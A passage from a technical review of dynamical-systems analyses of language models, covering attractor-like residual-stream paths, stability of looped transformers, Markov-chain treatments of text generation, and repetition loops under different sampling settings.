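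When Fernando and Guitchounts displaced paths at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths returned fairly close to the original one. Paths displaced at layer 0 often ended far away, and those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less, though they had almost no layers left to do so. The researchers call the dynamics in the lower layers "attractor-like" but acknowledge that such large displacements may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

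Two components are too few to establish that a path has returned. A displacement spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions has only about 2 percent of its length in any given plane, so a path can look fully recovered in the plot while remaining far away in the other dimensions. Principal components can also suggest dynamics that don't exist. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) shows that if many neurons carry the same signal with slightly different delays, the analysis produces extra components that resemble the signal's derivatives. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn more generally, in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that the patterns such methods reveal can be intuitive but misleading.

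Testing a single prompt also leaves unclear whether a displaced state returns to its own prompt's path or to one that all prompts roughly share in these two components. If the path is shared, the state may return to it without recovering anything specific to its prompt, and the model would have lost the prompt's content rather than corrected an error. Telling these cases apart would require displacing many prompts and checking whether each returns to its own path.

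In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used all 4,096 dimensions. They added a concept vector, such as one for "origami", to the tokens of one sentence in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, then compared the residual stream with that of an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned toward 1, and their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

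The cosine would rise even without correction, because the residual stream grows. A perpendicular displacement of length 5 gives a cosine of 0.89 when the vector has length 10 and 0.999 when it has length 100. The decay along the added vector is better evidence that later layers remove part of the disturbance. But the disturbance also spreads into other directions and affects the output. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model which of ten sentences they had changed, it chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time when the change was in an early layer.

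These experiments support only the claim that some middle layers reduce some large displacements. They don't justify the term "attractor" in the strict sense, because they test only a few displacements. Jacobians would be a better test of local stability.

### A common path with variation around it

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token passages and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They recorded the last token's vector after each layer, which gave one path per passage. The paths formed a narrow bundle around a common average.

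To find out how many dimensions matter, they kept only the K leading directions of the bundle of paths after each layer and measured the change in the predicted next-token probabilities. With K = 256, the change was about 10 percent of the typical difference between predictions for unrelated passages. The leading directions rotate slowly with depth, so the paths lie near a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. This is a much more demanding test of low dimensionality than a plot, because it measures how discarding the other directions affects the model's predictions.

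They then approximated the path from layer t to layer t + τ by

x(t + τ) = U(t + τ) Λ U(t)ᵀ x(t) + w.

The columns of U(t) are the leading directions at layer t, and Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of its spread at the two layers. The remainder w was close to Gaussian, with a variance proportional to e^{λ(t+τ)}, which grows by about 20 percent per layer in GPT-2 and 31 percent in Llama 2 7B. This leads to a stochastic differential equation with linear drift and growing noise, although the model itself is deterministic.

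A linear classifier could hardly distinguish the predicted positions from the real ones, with an accuracy of 46 to 61 percent. However, this agreement is weak evidence because the formula is built to give the predicted positions the same spread in every direction as the real ones. The size of the errors also doesn't fit a diffusion, in which errors accumulate with each step. The measured variance depends only on the target layer, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is about as inaccurate as predicting it from layer 12. This is probably because the formula matches directions by rank and ignores where each passage went.

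Their controls are more informative. Random token sequences followed a path close to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The controls also show that the bundle gets its shape from training. In an untrained GPT-2, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the law for the noise did not hold. When they randomized only the last 12 layers, the paths stopped at layer 12 and spread slightly.

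In Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, the last layer did not follow the pattern of the other layers. This resembles the late escape in the theory of Isobe and colleagues, but the last layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B did follow the pattern. Sarfati and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a possible cause of the difference.

Their equation summarizes the ensemble with few parameters, but it can't predict what the model will write. They suspect that the meaning of a passage lies in how it deviates from the common path, which the equation models as noise.

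### Prompts that converge by topic

Chytas and Singh (2026) studied these deviations in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, such as Narnia and Star Wars. At layer 24 the vectors formed a separate group for each world, even though the prompts shared almost no keywords. Programming languages separated most clearly at layer 19, books at layer 18 and natural languages at layer 27.

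To explain the convergence, the researchers propose that the layers contain an iterated function system for each concept. Such a system is a set of maps that each bring points closer together. Applying these maps repeatedly takes any starting set to the same final set, called the attractor. The researchers fit a single contracting map that, applied repeatedly, takes a concept's prompts from layer 0 to the layer where they converge.

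An affine map in 4,096 dimensions is easy to fit well because it has nearly 17 million parameters, and determining them would take more than 4,096 prompts. The "attractor" that Chytas and Singh use in practice is the average vector of a concept's prompts, at the layer where the concepts are farthest apart relative to their spread. This is a cluster center, and they compute it without applying any map repeatedly. If the vectors were approaching an attractor, they should also stay near it in later layers, but the method selects only the layer where the separation is greatest.

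The averages are still useful. In a test with made-up authors that a model is supposed to forget, Chytas and Singh blocked any answer whose vector was too similar to an author's average. For the smallest set of authors, this reduced the overlap with the forbidden answers from 97.7 to 0.5 percent, with no loss on other questions. For the largest set, it reduced the overlap only to 19.5 percent, while a competing method that requires training reduced it to 6.9 percent.

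They also had a model rewrite toxic sentences while they subtracted the average vector of toxic sentences at layer 16. The toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7, but the score for overlap with reference texts also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3. Both methods require only that a concept has a consistent direction at some layer. The methods would work equally well if no layer were contracting, so their success is not evidence for attractors.

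### Reasoning errors along the path

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests whether the path through the layers shows that an answer is wrong. It runs a question with each of several candidate answers through a model and trains a detector to pick the correct one from the internal vectors. An earlier method, Truth as a Trajectory, uses only the displacement from each layer to the next, h_{l+1} − h_l. The new detector also uses the state's location, described by which of 128 regions the answer is assigned to and by the vector's direction at six layers in the middle of the network.

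The researchers trained each detector on one set of questions and tested it on others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average accuracy on question sets absent from training was as follows, where a linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the vectors of a single layer:

| Training questions | Linear probe | Displacement only | Displacement and location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
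| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Displacements can't contain more information than the full state, because the vectors of all tokens at one layer determine the next step. Their advantage is that they carry less information about the answer's wording. A regression partly reconstructed the wording from a single layer's vector (R² = 0.086) but recovered almost nothing from the displacement (0.007). A detector that can't rely on wording is less likely to learn quirks of its training questions. But the displacement also leaves out useful information about the state, and the two added descriptions restore some of it.

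Reading the location from the middle third of the network gave the highest average accuracy on reasoning questions, 75.6 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for the first third and 69.5 percent for the last. Using all 32 layers gave 74.0 percent. The signal of an error is therefore clearest in the middle third, but the error itself may arise elsewhere.

The detectors also recognized factual errors, although they had not been trained on any. But on three of the four factual tests, choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability worked better. On news texts, for example, this method scored 72.3 percent and the detectors 58.2 percent.

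The idea of using displacements came from the dynamical description, and it helped detectors transfer to new questions in five of the six cases. The further gain of 7 to 12 points came from the state's location, which the detector uses without regard to layer order.

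## Models that apply the same layers repeatedly

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped transformer runs one block of layers again and again on the vectors of all tokens before it produces the next token. If h_r is the state after r loops and e is the embedded input, then

h_{r+1} = F(h_r, e).

Since e stays the same, every loop applies the same rule, so the system is autonomous from loop to loop. Adding loops adds no weights, so a trained model can run for more loops than it did in training. Ideally, this would give it more computation for hard problems without any written reasoning.

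### When a fixed point is stable

Let h* be a fixed point and δ_r a small displacement from it after r loops. To a good approximation,

δ_{r+1} = Jδ_r,

where J is the Jacobian of F at h*. The displacement shrinks to zero in the long run if all eigenvalues of J lie inside the unit circle of the complex plane, meaning that their absolute values are below 1. The largest of these absolute values is the spectral radius ρ(J). If it is above 1, some displacements grow and trajectories almost always leave. If it is exactly 1, the approximation doesn't settle the question.

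When the state is a single number, J is the derivative of the rule. The rule x → x² − 1 has derivative −1.24 at its fixed point −0.618, so nearby trajectories move away from that point and switch sides at every step.

With two numbers, the state can also rotate. Consider

(x, y) → (0.6x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.6y),

which has its fixed point at the origin. The eigenvalues are the complex pair 0.6 ± 0.6i, with absolute value 0.85 and angle 45 degrees. Each step therefore turns the point by 45 degrees and brings it 15 percent closer to the origin. From (1, 0) it moves to (0.6, 0.6), (0, 0.72), (−0.43, 0.43) and (−0.52, 0), and it completes a full turn after eight steps at (0.27, 0). This is a decaying spiral. If we replace 0.6 with 0.8, the absolute value is 1.13 and the point spirals outward.

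The condition describes only how small displacements behave in the long run. Both eigenvalues of the map (x, y) → (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) are 0.5, but the point (0, 1) jumps to (10, 0.5) before approaching the origin. In a nonlinear system, such a jump could take the state out of the basin.

### What trained models do

Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, starts each computation from a random state. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* and found that many token vectors converged, while some orbited and others moved steadily in one direction.

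In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured how far each state was from the final one.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input fed back? | Settles? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
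| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

Ouro kept drifting even though its change per loop became small. Small steps don't prove convergence, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero but their sum grows without bound.

When a looped model settles, its state still changes from layer to layer inside the block. The first section's alternating rules, x → x/2 + 1 and x → x/2 + 3, act like a block of two layers, and the state settles at 3.33 after the first and 4.67 after the second. Likewise, the state in a settled model has a separate fixed point after each layer, and it follows the same path through the block in every loop.

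To find out how common orbits and slides are, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set. They counted a token as settled if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final vector in at least 90 percent of the loops. In Huginn, only 0.02 percent of tokens did not settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits, the share rose to 0.14 percent, and nearly all of these tokens were orbits. A prompt of equal length made only of padding tokens gave 0.05 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. With the long system prompt, 2.8 percent of questions contained at least one unsettled token.

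These shares probably understate how often orbits occur. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so the method counts orbits smaller than that as fixed points. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting plots and warn that the exact shares depend on them. Orbits and slides were still rare under every setting they tried.

They also examined the states after the block's intermediate layers. In a math prompt with orbits, these states orbited too, so the state followed a short cycle through the layers on each pass, and that cycle moved around a longer one over repeated passes. On some tokens, the states at one layer orbited while those at another counted as settled. If the full state at one layer repeated exactly, the states at all layers would have to repeat, so this mixture must come from the thresholds used to classify the states or from movement in other tokens.

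Tokens in the same text also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that later tokens in Huginn sometimes settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position correlates at only 0.14 with the number of loops it needs.

The architecture doesn't fully determine the long-run behavior. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026), Kim reports that networks with the same architecture, training objective and accuracy fell into different regimes depending strongly on their initial weights. One regime involves a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the unit circle and the spiral around the fixed point stops decaying.

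### Whether oscillation is useful

Park and Rusch (2026) asked in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* whether oscillation contributes to the computation or only delays settling. They studied two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Near a solution, the slowest component of FPRM (the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model) flips from side to side, with a median rotation of 179.7 degrees per step. The slowest component of HRM (the Hierarchical Reasoning Model) rotates by a median of 3.9 degrees per step, so it spirals, taking about 92 steps per turn.

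A slow component can hold back the rest of the state. Suppose u → −0.98u and v → 0.5v + u. Without u, the number v would halve at every step, but with u it soon shrinks by only 2 percent per step. If the slowest component shrinks by a factor r per step, the number of steps until the displacement is below δ is approximately

ln(1/δ) / (−ln r).

To shrink a displacement a thousandfold takes about 66 steps for r = 0.9 and 687 for r = 0.99.

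Park and Rusch tested this by halving or removing the slow oscillating component once, near a solution, and letting the unmodified model continue. Using only the Jacobian and the state before the change, they correctly predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. Removing the component reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. These were real quantitative predictions, since nothing was fitted to the later trajectory. But they tested them only close to solutions, where the linear approximation should be accurate, and only at solutions whose slowest component oscillates.

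Oscillation may be useful earlier in the computation. When Park and Rusch persistently halved the oscillation in FPRM before its answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). An equally large reduction in a direction that didn't oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (0 to 2.8). Halving the oscillation after the answer had stabilized had no effect on accuracy.

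There is therefore good evidence that late oscillation only delays settling in these models. The evidence that early oscillation helps is weaker, because the two intervals overlap. Park and Rusch did not test language models, so Huginn's orbits may have a different role.

### Why the input has to be fed back

Convergence is useless if every input leads to the same state. This happens under x → x/2 + 1 when the input only sets the starting value, because x approaches 2 from any start. If the input e is instead added at every step, as in x → x/2 + e, then x approaches 2e, which depends on the input but not on the starting value.

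Labovich (2026) generalizes this argument in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, which reserves the word "autonomous" for loops without input feedback. In these loops, a fixed point solves F(h) = h, which has as many equations as unknowns. For almost all weights, the solutions are isolated points that don't depend on the input. The input sets only the starting state, so it can only select which basin of attraction the loop starts in.

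That selection is also hard to learn. If ρ(J) < 1, the effect of a small change in the input fades exponentially with each loop, and so does the training signal about the input. If ρ(J) > 1, the state practically never reaches the fixed point, and if ρ(J) = 1, convergence is very slow. With feedback, a stable fixed point responds smoothly to the input:

dh*/de = (I − J)^{−1} ∂F/∂e.

In the example x → x/2 + e, this gives 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2.

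Labovich trained small looped models on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, a task on strings of bits. The prefix-sum models trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 512-bit strings. Every model without feedback scored zero on the longer strings, while the best models with feedback solved them. On chess and Sudoku, where the input size is fixed, models without feedback had some success on harder problems but did worse than those with feedback.

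Feedback also reduces the influence of the previous state. In several models, the loop begins by combining the old state h and the input e as Ah + Be, where A and B are learned matrices. Without feedback, A is the identity, so it doesn't shrink the old state. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of A between 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models, which are ordinary pretrained models converted to loops. These values describe only the linear part of the update, so they don't show that the full Jacobian meets the stability condition.

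A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number in a Parcae model with 140 million parameters and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1. Training used about 8 loops on average and never more than 16. When they ran the models for up to 128 loops, the state of the version with value 1 grew and its predictions got worse beyond its training range, while the stable versions predicted nearly as well as before. Since they changed little else, this supports the claim that instability causes the failure.

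### Normalization and boundedness

Pre-layer normalization lets the residual stream grow, and in a loop this growth can continue indefinitely. Outer normalization, such as post-layer normalization, rescales the state itself after each update, and its Jacobian can shrink the Jacobian of the whole loop. In Labovich's Sudoku models, the loop's Jacobian had a spectral radius below 1 at every converged state, and leaving the normalization out of the calculation raised the spectral radius substantially. The best models with outer normalization beat the best without it by 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

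FPRM instead multiplies the old state by learned factors below 1 and sets the weights of the updates and the input accordingly, as *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) describes. This keeps the state bounded, much as a number between 0 and 1 stays in that range when it is repeatedly averaged with others in the range.

A bounded state can still give wrong answers. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers, without feeding the input back in. With normalization only inside the updates, the models stayed accurate for some extra loops, but accuracy collapsed as the state grew. With outer normalization, the state stayed bounded but settled where the answers were poor. Labovich's argument would lead us to expect this second result in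 loops without feedback.

### Training for stability

Yang and colleagues introduced a training method called STARS in May 2026. It draws a random number of loops for each batch and adds to the usual loss a penalty on an estimate of the Jacobian's spectral radius. A standard way to estimate this radius is to multiply a random vector by the Jacobian many times and measure how much the vector stretches. STARS uses a single step of this procedure to save computation.

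That step doesn't isolate the spectral radius. In the STARS pseudocode, the penalty is the square of the factor by which J stretches a random direction. Its average is the sum of the squared entries of J divided by the dimension of J. STARS therefore reduces the overall size of the Jacobian, and one unstable direction among thousands may add little to the penalty. STARS applies the penalty at states along the trajectory because finding the fixed point would take too much computation.

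On the addition task, STARS reached 100 percent accuracy at every loop count they tried, although the loop still had no input feedback. This doesn't contradict Labovich, because a sum consists of digits with ten possible values each, and selecting among basins may be enough for that. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro, with the following average accuracies on five sets of math problems:

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
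| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro 1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Ouro with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, STARS roughly halved the drop in accuracy between four and eight loops. Accuracy still fell, even though this model's training used between 1 and 16 loops, with about a sixth of the draws above eight. If the model's states had settled by the fourth loop, four more would have changed almost nothing, so on many problems STARS evidently didn't bring it to a fixed point.

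Stability can also result from how gradients are computed. Huang and colleagues trained a model with exactly five loops, then ran it for 64 loops. Perplexity rose by more than 25 percent when training had passed gradients through all five loops, but by at most 2 percent when it had passed them through only the last two.

### What stability predicts about accuracy

Near a fixed point, a model's state no longer depends on the path it took to get there, and Huang and colleagues used this to save memory. A looped model normally stores separate keys and values for every loop, but once its state has settled, those from the last loop should be enough. Keeping only the last loop's keys and values worked for models trained with varying numbers of loops, and the best version lost at most 0.4 points on average across a set of standard tests. A model of the same size (1.6 billion parameters) that was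 always trained with five loops fell from 50.6 to 21.2 percent on GSM8K. The theory correctly predicted which models would tolerate a change that training had not targeted.

Whether a model settles is much less informative about whether its answer is right. At four loops, Ouro scored 75.2 percent on GSM8K without ever settling, while Retrofitted Llama, which does settle, scored 14.0 percent in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The models had different training, so this doesn't show that instability helps, but it does show that a model can do well at its training depth without a fixed point. More loops in a stable model may also add little. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found that Huginn gained less accuracy from extra loops than from writing out its reasoning.

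*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) gives a reason for this limitation. Once a state has reached a fixed point, every further loop has the same Jacobian and the same output, so we can't tell from either how the model got there. In the paper, 64 looped models all had perfect accuracy on problems like those in training. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and changing only the random seed of one training recipe gave accuracies from 10 to 95 percent. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports similar variation between training runs on binary addition.

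Sometimes the right answer appears partway through the trajectory rather than at the end. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a looped attention block that determines which points of a graph are connected. Extra loops let it solve harder graphs, but only within a finite window of loop counts. For such a task, the model has to stop within that window, and a stable fixed point beyond it would preserve a wrong answer.

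Training with more loops doesn't always help. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to compare coding models trained with different numbers of loops. The score rose from 43.0 percent with one loop to 64.4 percent with two, then fell to 27.6 percent with three. The paper attributes the decline to a drawback of its particular design that occurs at each loop boundary, so the result isn't evidence of an unstable fixed point.

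### Why these results don't carry over to ordinary transformers

The eigenvalue condition requires the same Jacobian at every step, but an ordinary transformer has a different one in each layer. Even if every Jacobian has small eigenvalues, their product may have large ones. The maps (x, y) → (2y, 0) and (x, y) → (0, 2x) each have 0 as their only eigenvalue, and applying either one twice takes every point to the origin. But if we alternate them, starting with the second, the point (1, 0) moves to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). For an ordinary model, we therefore have to measure the product of the Jacobians over its actual layers, as the finite-time Lyapunov exponent does.

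Looped and ordinary models resemble each other in how widely each layer spreads its attention over the text. Blayney and colleagues measured this spread layer by layer and found a correlation of 0.89 between one pass through Retrofitted Llama and the ordinary Llama model of matching size. This suggests that the layers have similar roles, but it doesn't imply similar stability, because an ordinary model's state passes through each layer only once.

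## Text generation as a path through context states

An ordinary transformer applies the same rule each time it generates a token. The state is the text in the context window, and each step appends a token and, when the window is full, drops the oldest one. For example, if the window holds three words, generating "down" after "the cat sat" changes the state to "cat sat down".

### A Markov chain with finitely many states

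*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) studies this rule for any model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens. The states are all texts of at most K tokens, so there are T + T² + … + T^K of them. Each step lengthens the text until the window is full, and from then on the run moves only among the T^K full windows.

From any full window, the model can reach any other in exactly K steps by writing out the new window's tokens one at a time. Each of these tokens has a positive probability, because softmax never gives exactly zero. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every prompt.

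*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the same append-and-drop rule to n-gram models, which predict each token from the previous n − 1. For these models, a unique stationary distribution requires the extra assumption that every context can eventually lead to every other. An n-gram model fitted by simple counting can violate this assumption, because it gives zero probability to any continuation that doesn't appear in its training text.

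### A model with 14 states

Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-style model on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. The vocabulary has 2 tokens and the context window holds 3, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, 8 of which fill the window. They prompted the model with every state, put the resulting transition probabilities in a 14 × 14 matrix and raised the matrix to successively higher powers. Once all the rows are equal, the starting text no longer affects how likely the model is to be in each state.

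| Sampling temperature | Steps until the start no longer matters |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 1 | About 300 |
| 2 | About 30 |

The rule behind the data may explain why temperature matters so much. If the next token is 0 when the window's sum is even and 1 when it is odd, the eight full windows fall into four separate cycles. The windows 000 and 111 each lead back to themselves, 010 and 101 alternate, and 001, 011, 110 and 100 repeat in that order. A model that always followed this rule would stay in the cycle where it started. Sampling lets it occasionally break the rule and move to another cycle.

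Suppose the logit of the correct token is 4.6 above that of the other. The wrong token then comes up 1 percent of the time at temperature 1, 9 percent at temperature 2 and about once in 10 billion steps at temperature 0.2. The chain still has a unique stationary distribution at temperature 0.2, but that distribution does not describe a run of a million steps, during which each cycle is a metastable state.

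### Why the convergence bound is empty for real models

Zekri and colleagues also proved a bound on the speed of convergence. After n steps, with n at least K, the probability of being in any given state differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^{⌊n/K⌋ − 1},

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. The probability of ending in a given state depends on the start, and every K steps shrink the range of possible values by at least the factor 1 − 2ε.

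The bound falls very slowly for large models because ε is tiny. From any full window, the probabilities of the T^K windows that can follow after K steps add up to 1, so the smallest of them is at most T^{−K}. This limits ε to 1/8 for the 14-state model and to about 10^{−4,814} for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024. For GPT-2, the bound therefore takes more than 10^4,816 steps to fall to one half.

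At practical lengths, the bound gives no information about how quickly real models converge. It would be just as useless for a model that chose every token uniformly at random, even though that model would reach its stationary distribution exactly after K steps. Zekri and colleagues plotted the bound for three large language models with ε set to 10^{−6}, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ε can be that large only if the window holds a single token.

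Even an exact convergence time would be of limited interest, because the stationary distribution gives zero probability to every text shorter than the window. A model with a 100,000-token window that writes a 3,000-token answer to a short question never reaches a state with nonzero probability under that distribution. Zekri and colleagues interpret the distribution as a proxy for the model's understanding of language, but it describes text that people rarely let a model run long enough to produce.

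Software also normally stops when the model generates a special end-of-text token. This adds a "stopped" state that a run can't leave. Because there are finitely many states and the end-of-text token has some positive probability in each, a run that samples from the full vocabulary eventually stops with probability one. The theorem's stationary distribution applies only if the software ignores this token.

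Some systems also change the rule through context compression, which replaces the older part of a long text with a summary. This shortens the state, so short texts can recur. If the same model writes the summary by a fixed procedure, the process is still a Markov chain, but not the one in the theorem. Tool results, such as those from a web search, come from outside the model. Pakniyat's *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* treats them as jumps in the state, which the model triggers when it writes a tool call.

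### Cycles without chance and traps with it

Greedy decoding with a finite window must eventually end in a cycle, as the first section explained. Pakniyat proves this and concludes that this cycling directly explains why greedy decoding produces repetitive text.

That conclusion is too strong, because the proof guarantees only that a state repeats within as many steps as there are states. If the next token were a random but fixed function of the window, GPT-2 would typically need on the order of 10^2,407 steps to repeat a state. Farid found that greedy decoding fell into a loop within 320 tokens for 37 of 40 prompts, both in GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M, a small research model. GPT-2's window was not yet full by then, so no state had recurred. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the model keeps choosing the same continuation while its context grows.

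When the model samples from the full vocabulary, it can eventually get from any full window to any other, so a run can't stay forever within only some of them. The set of all full windows is therefore the only attractor in the strict sense. A repeated sentence, or a topic that the model seems unable to leave, can be at most metastable.

Most sampling software, however, doesn't sample from the full vocabulary. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when these rules make a loop impossible to leave. Under top-p with a threshold above one half, a token is the only candidate exactly when its probability is at least the threshold. If the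 threshold is 0.9, a loop token with probability 0.91 is the only candidate, while one with probability 0.89 leaves at least one alternative.

A run is in a true trap if no position in its loop has an exit, however often the loop repeats. A model may have many such traps, and its stationary distribution is then no longer unique. Low temperatures make traps more likely when the software applies temperature before truncation. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with an original probability of 0.823 is enough by itself to meet a truncation threshold of 0.9.

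Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For 71 to 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model, sampling with top-p at 0.9 could not break the repetition at any point in the last ten repeats. Sampling from the full vocabulary could break it for every passage.

The difference matters less in practice than in theory. Chen and Wang also had two models write structured text such as JSON and tables, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and counted how many of 360 outputs repeated themselves until the limit:

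| Sampling | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6, truncated) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, full vocabulary | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, full vocabulary | 24 | 0 |

Switching to the full vocabulary at temperature 0.6 removed every true trap, but it removed only 10 and 26 percent of the loops that reached the token limit. A reader of the output can't distinguish a metastable loop that lasts past the token limit from a permanent one.

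Metastable states also occur in texts of fixed length. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) concerns a sampler that repeatedly redraws words in a sentence, using a model that fills in hidden words. At moderate to low temperatures, its chains got stuck in some states for thousands of steps. Copies don't accumulate in such a text, so copying can't be the only cause of metastability.

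### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a loop changes a model's probabilities. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text and gave it contexts in which one sentence appeared up to 100 times in a row. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random token generator.

When a sentence was repeated once, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, even in the random sentences. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then leveled off. They rose faster for sentences that were already likely in the first copy. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it is so prone to loops.

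This self-reinforcement contradicts an earlier theory by Fu and colleagues, who approximated a language model by a Markov chain whose state is only the last word. In that chain, the probability of continuing a loop is the same on every pass. If the state is the whole context window, each repetition of the loop changes the state, so the probability can rise.

More recent models behave the same way. In the eleven models Chen and Wang studied, the median log-odds of the loop token after 200 repetitions was between 6 and 18, depending on the model. At log-odds of 6, a model deviates from the loop about once in 400 tokens, and at 18 about once in 66 million.

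### How long a loop lasts

Farid calculated how the chance of leaving a loop depends on the sampling temperature τ. At each position, a rival token whose logit is Δ below that of the loop token has e^{−Δ/τ} times its probability. At low temperatures, the chance of leaving during one cycle of the loop is therefore approximately

m e^{−Δ_min/τ},

where Δ_min is the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and m is the number of rival tokens with that gap. The Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions has the same form, with an energy barrier in place of the gap. Here the law is simply a consequence of the formula for sampling, so it would hold for any model with a fixed gap. How the gap changes as the loop continues is an empirical question.

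In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 0.5, the closest rival was therefore about half as probable as the loop token in the second cycle and about 1/1,400 as probable in the twentieth.

If the gap grew steadily without limit, the chance of leaving the loop would shrink so fast that its sum over all future cycles would be finite. A run could then stay in the loop forever with positive probability, even with the full vocabulary available. This requires a context that grows forever, so it doesn't contradict the claim that full-vocabulary sampling has no permanent traps in a finite window. Once a finite window contains only copies, the same few states recur and the gap stops growing. In most of Farid's loops, the curve that best fitted the gap levelled off within a few cycles.

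There is therefore no fixed temperature below which a loop is permanent. For GPT-2, half of the loops survive a single cycle at temperature 0.67, but the temperature must be lowered to 0.40 for half to survive 1,024 cycles. When Farid sampled 200-token texts from GPT-2, 68 percent ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. For Pythia-160M, the shares were 74, 48 and 0 percent.

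Raising the temperature enough to prevent loops can make the text incoherent. GPT-2 produced coherent text most often at temperature 0.8, according to automatic measures of repetition and surprise. It did so in 82 percent of cases at that temperature, but in fewer than 25 percent at 0.6 and at 0.9. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) describes a repetitive phase at low temperature and an incomprehensible one at high temperature, with natural language close to the boundary. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports three regimes, called frozen, sensible and random, with boundaries at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5.

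*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* suggests that "phase transition" may be too strong a term for the upper boundary and "crossover" more accurate, because the same change appears in a simple model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores context. The boundary may therefore have little to do with how language models process text.

### Why models copy themselves

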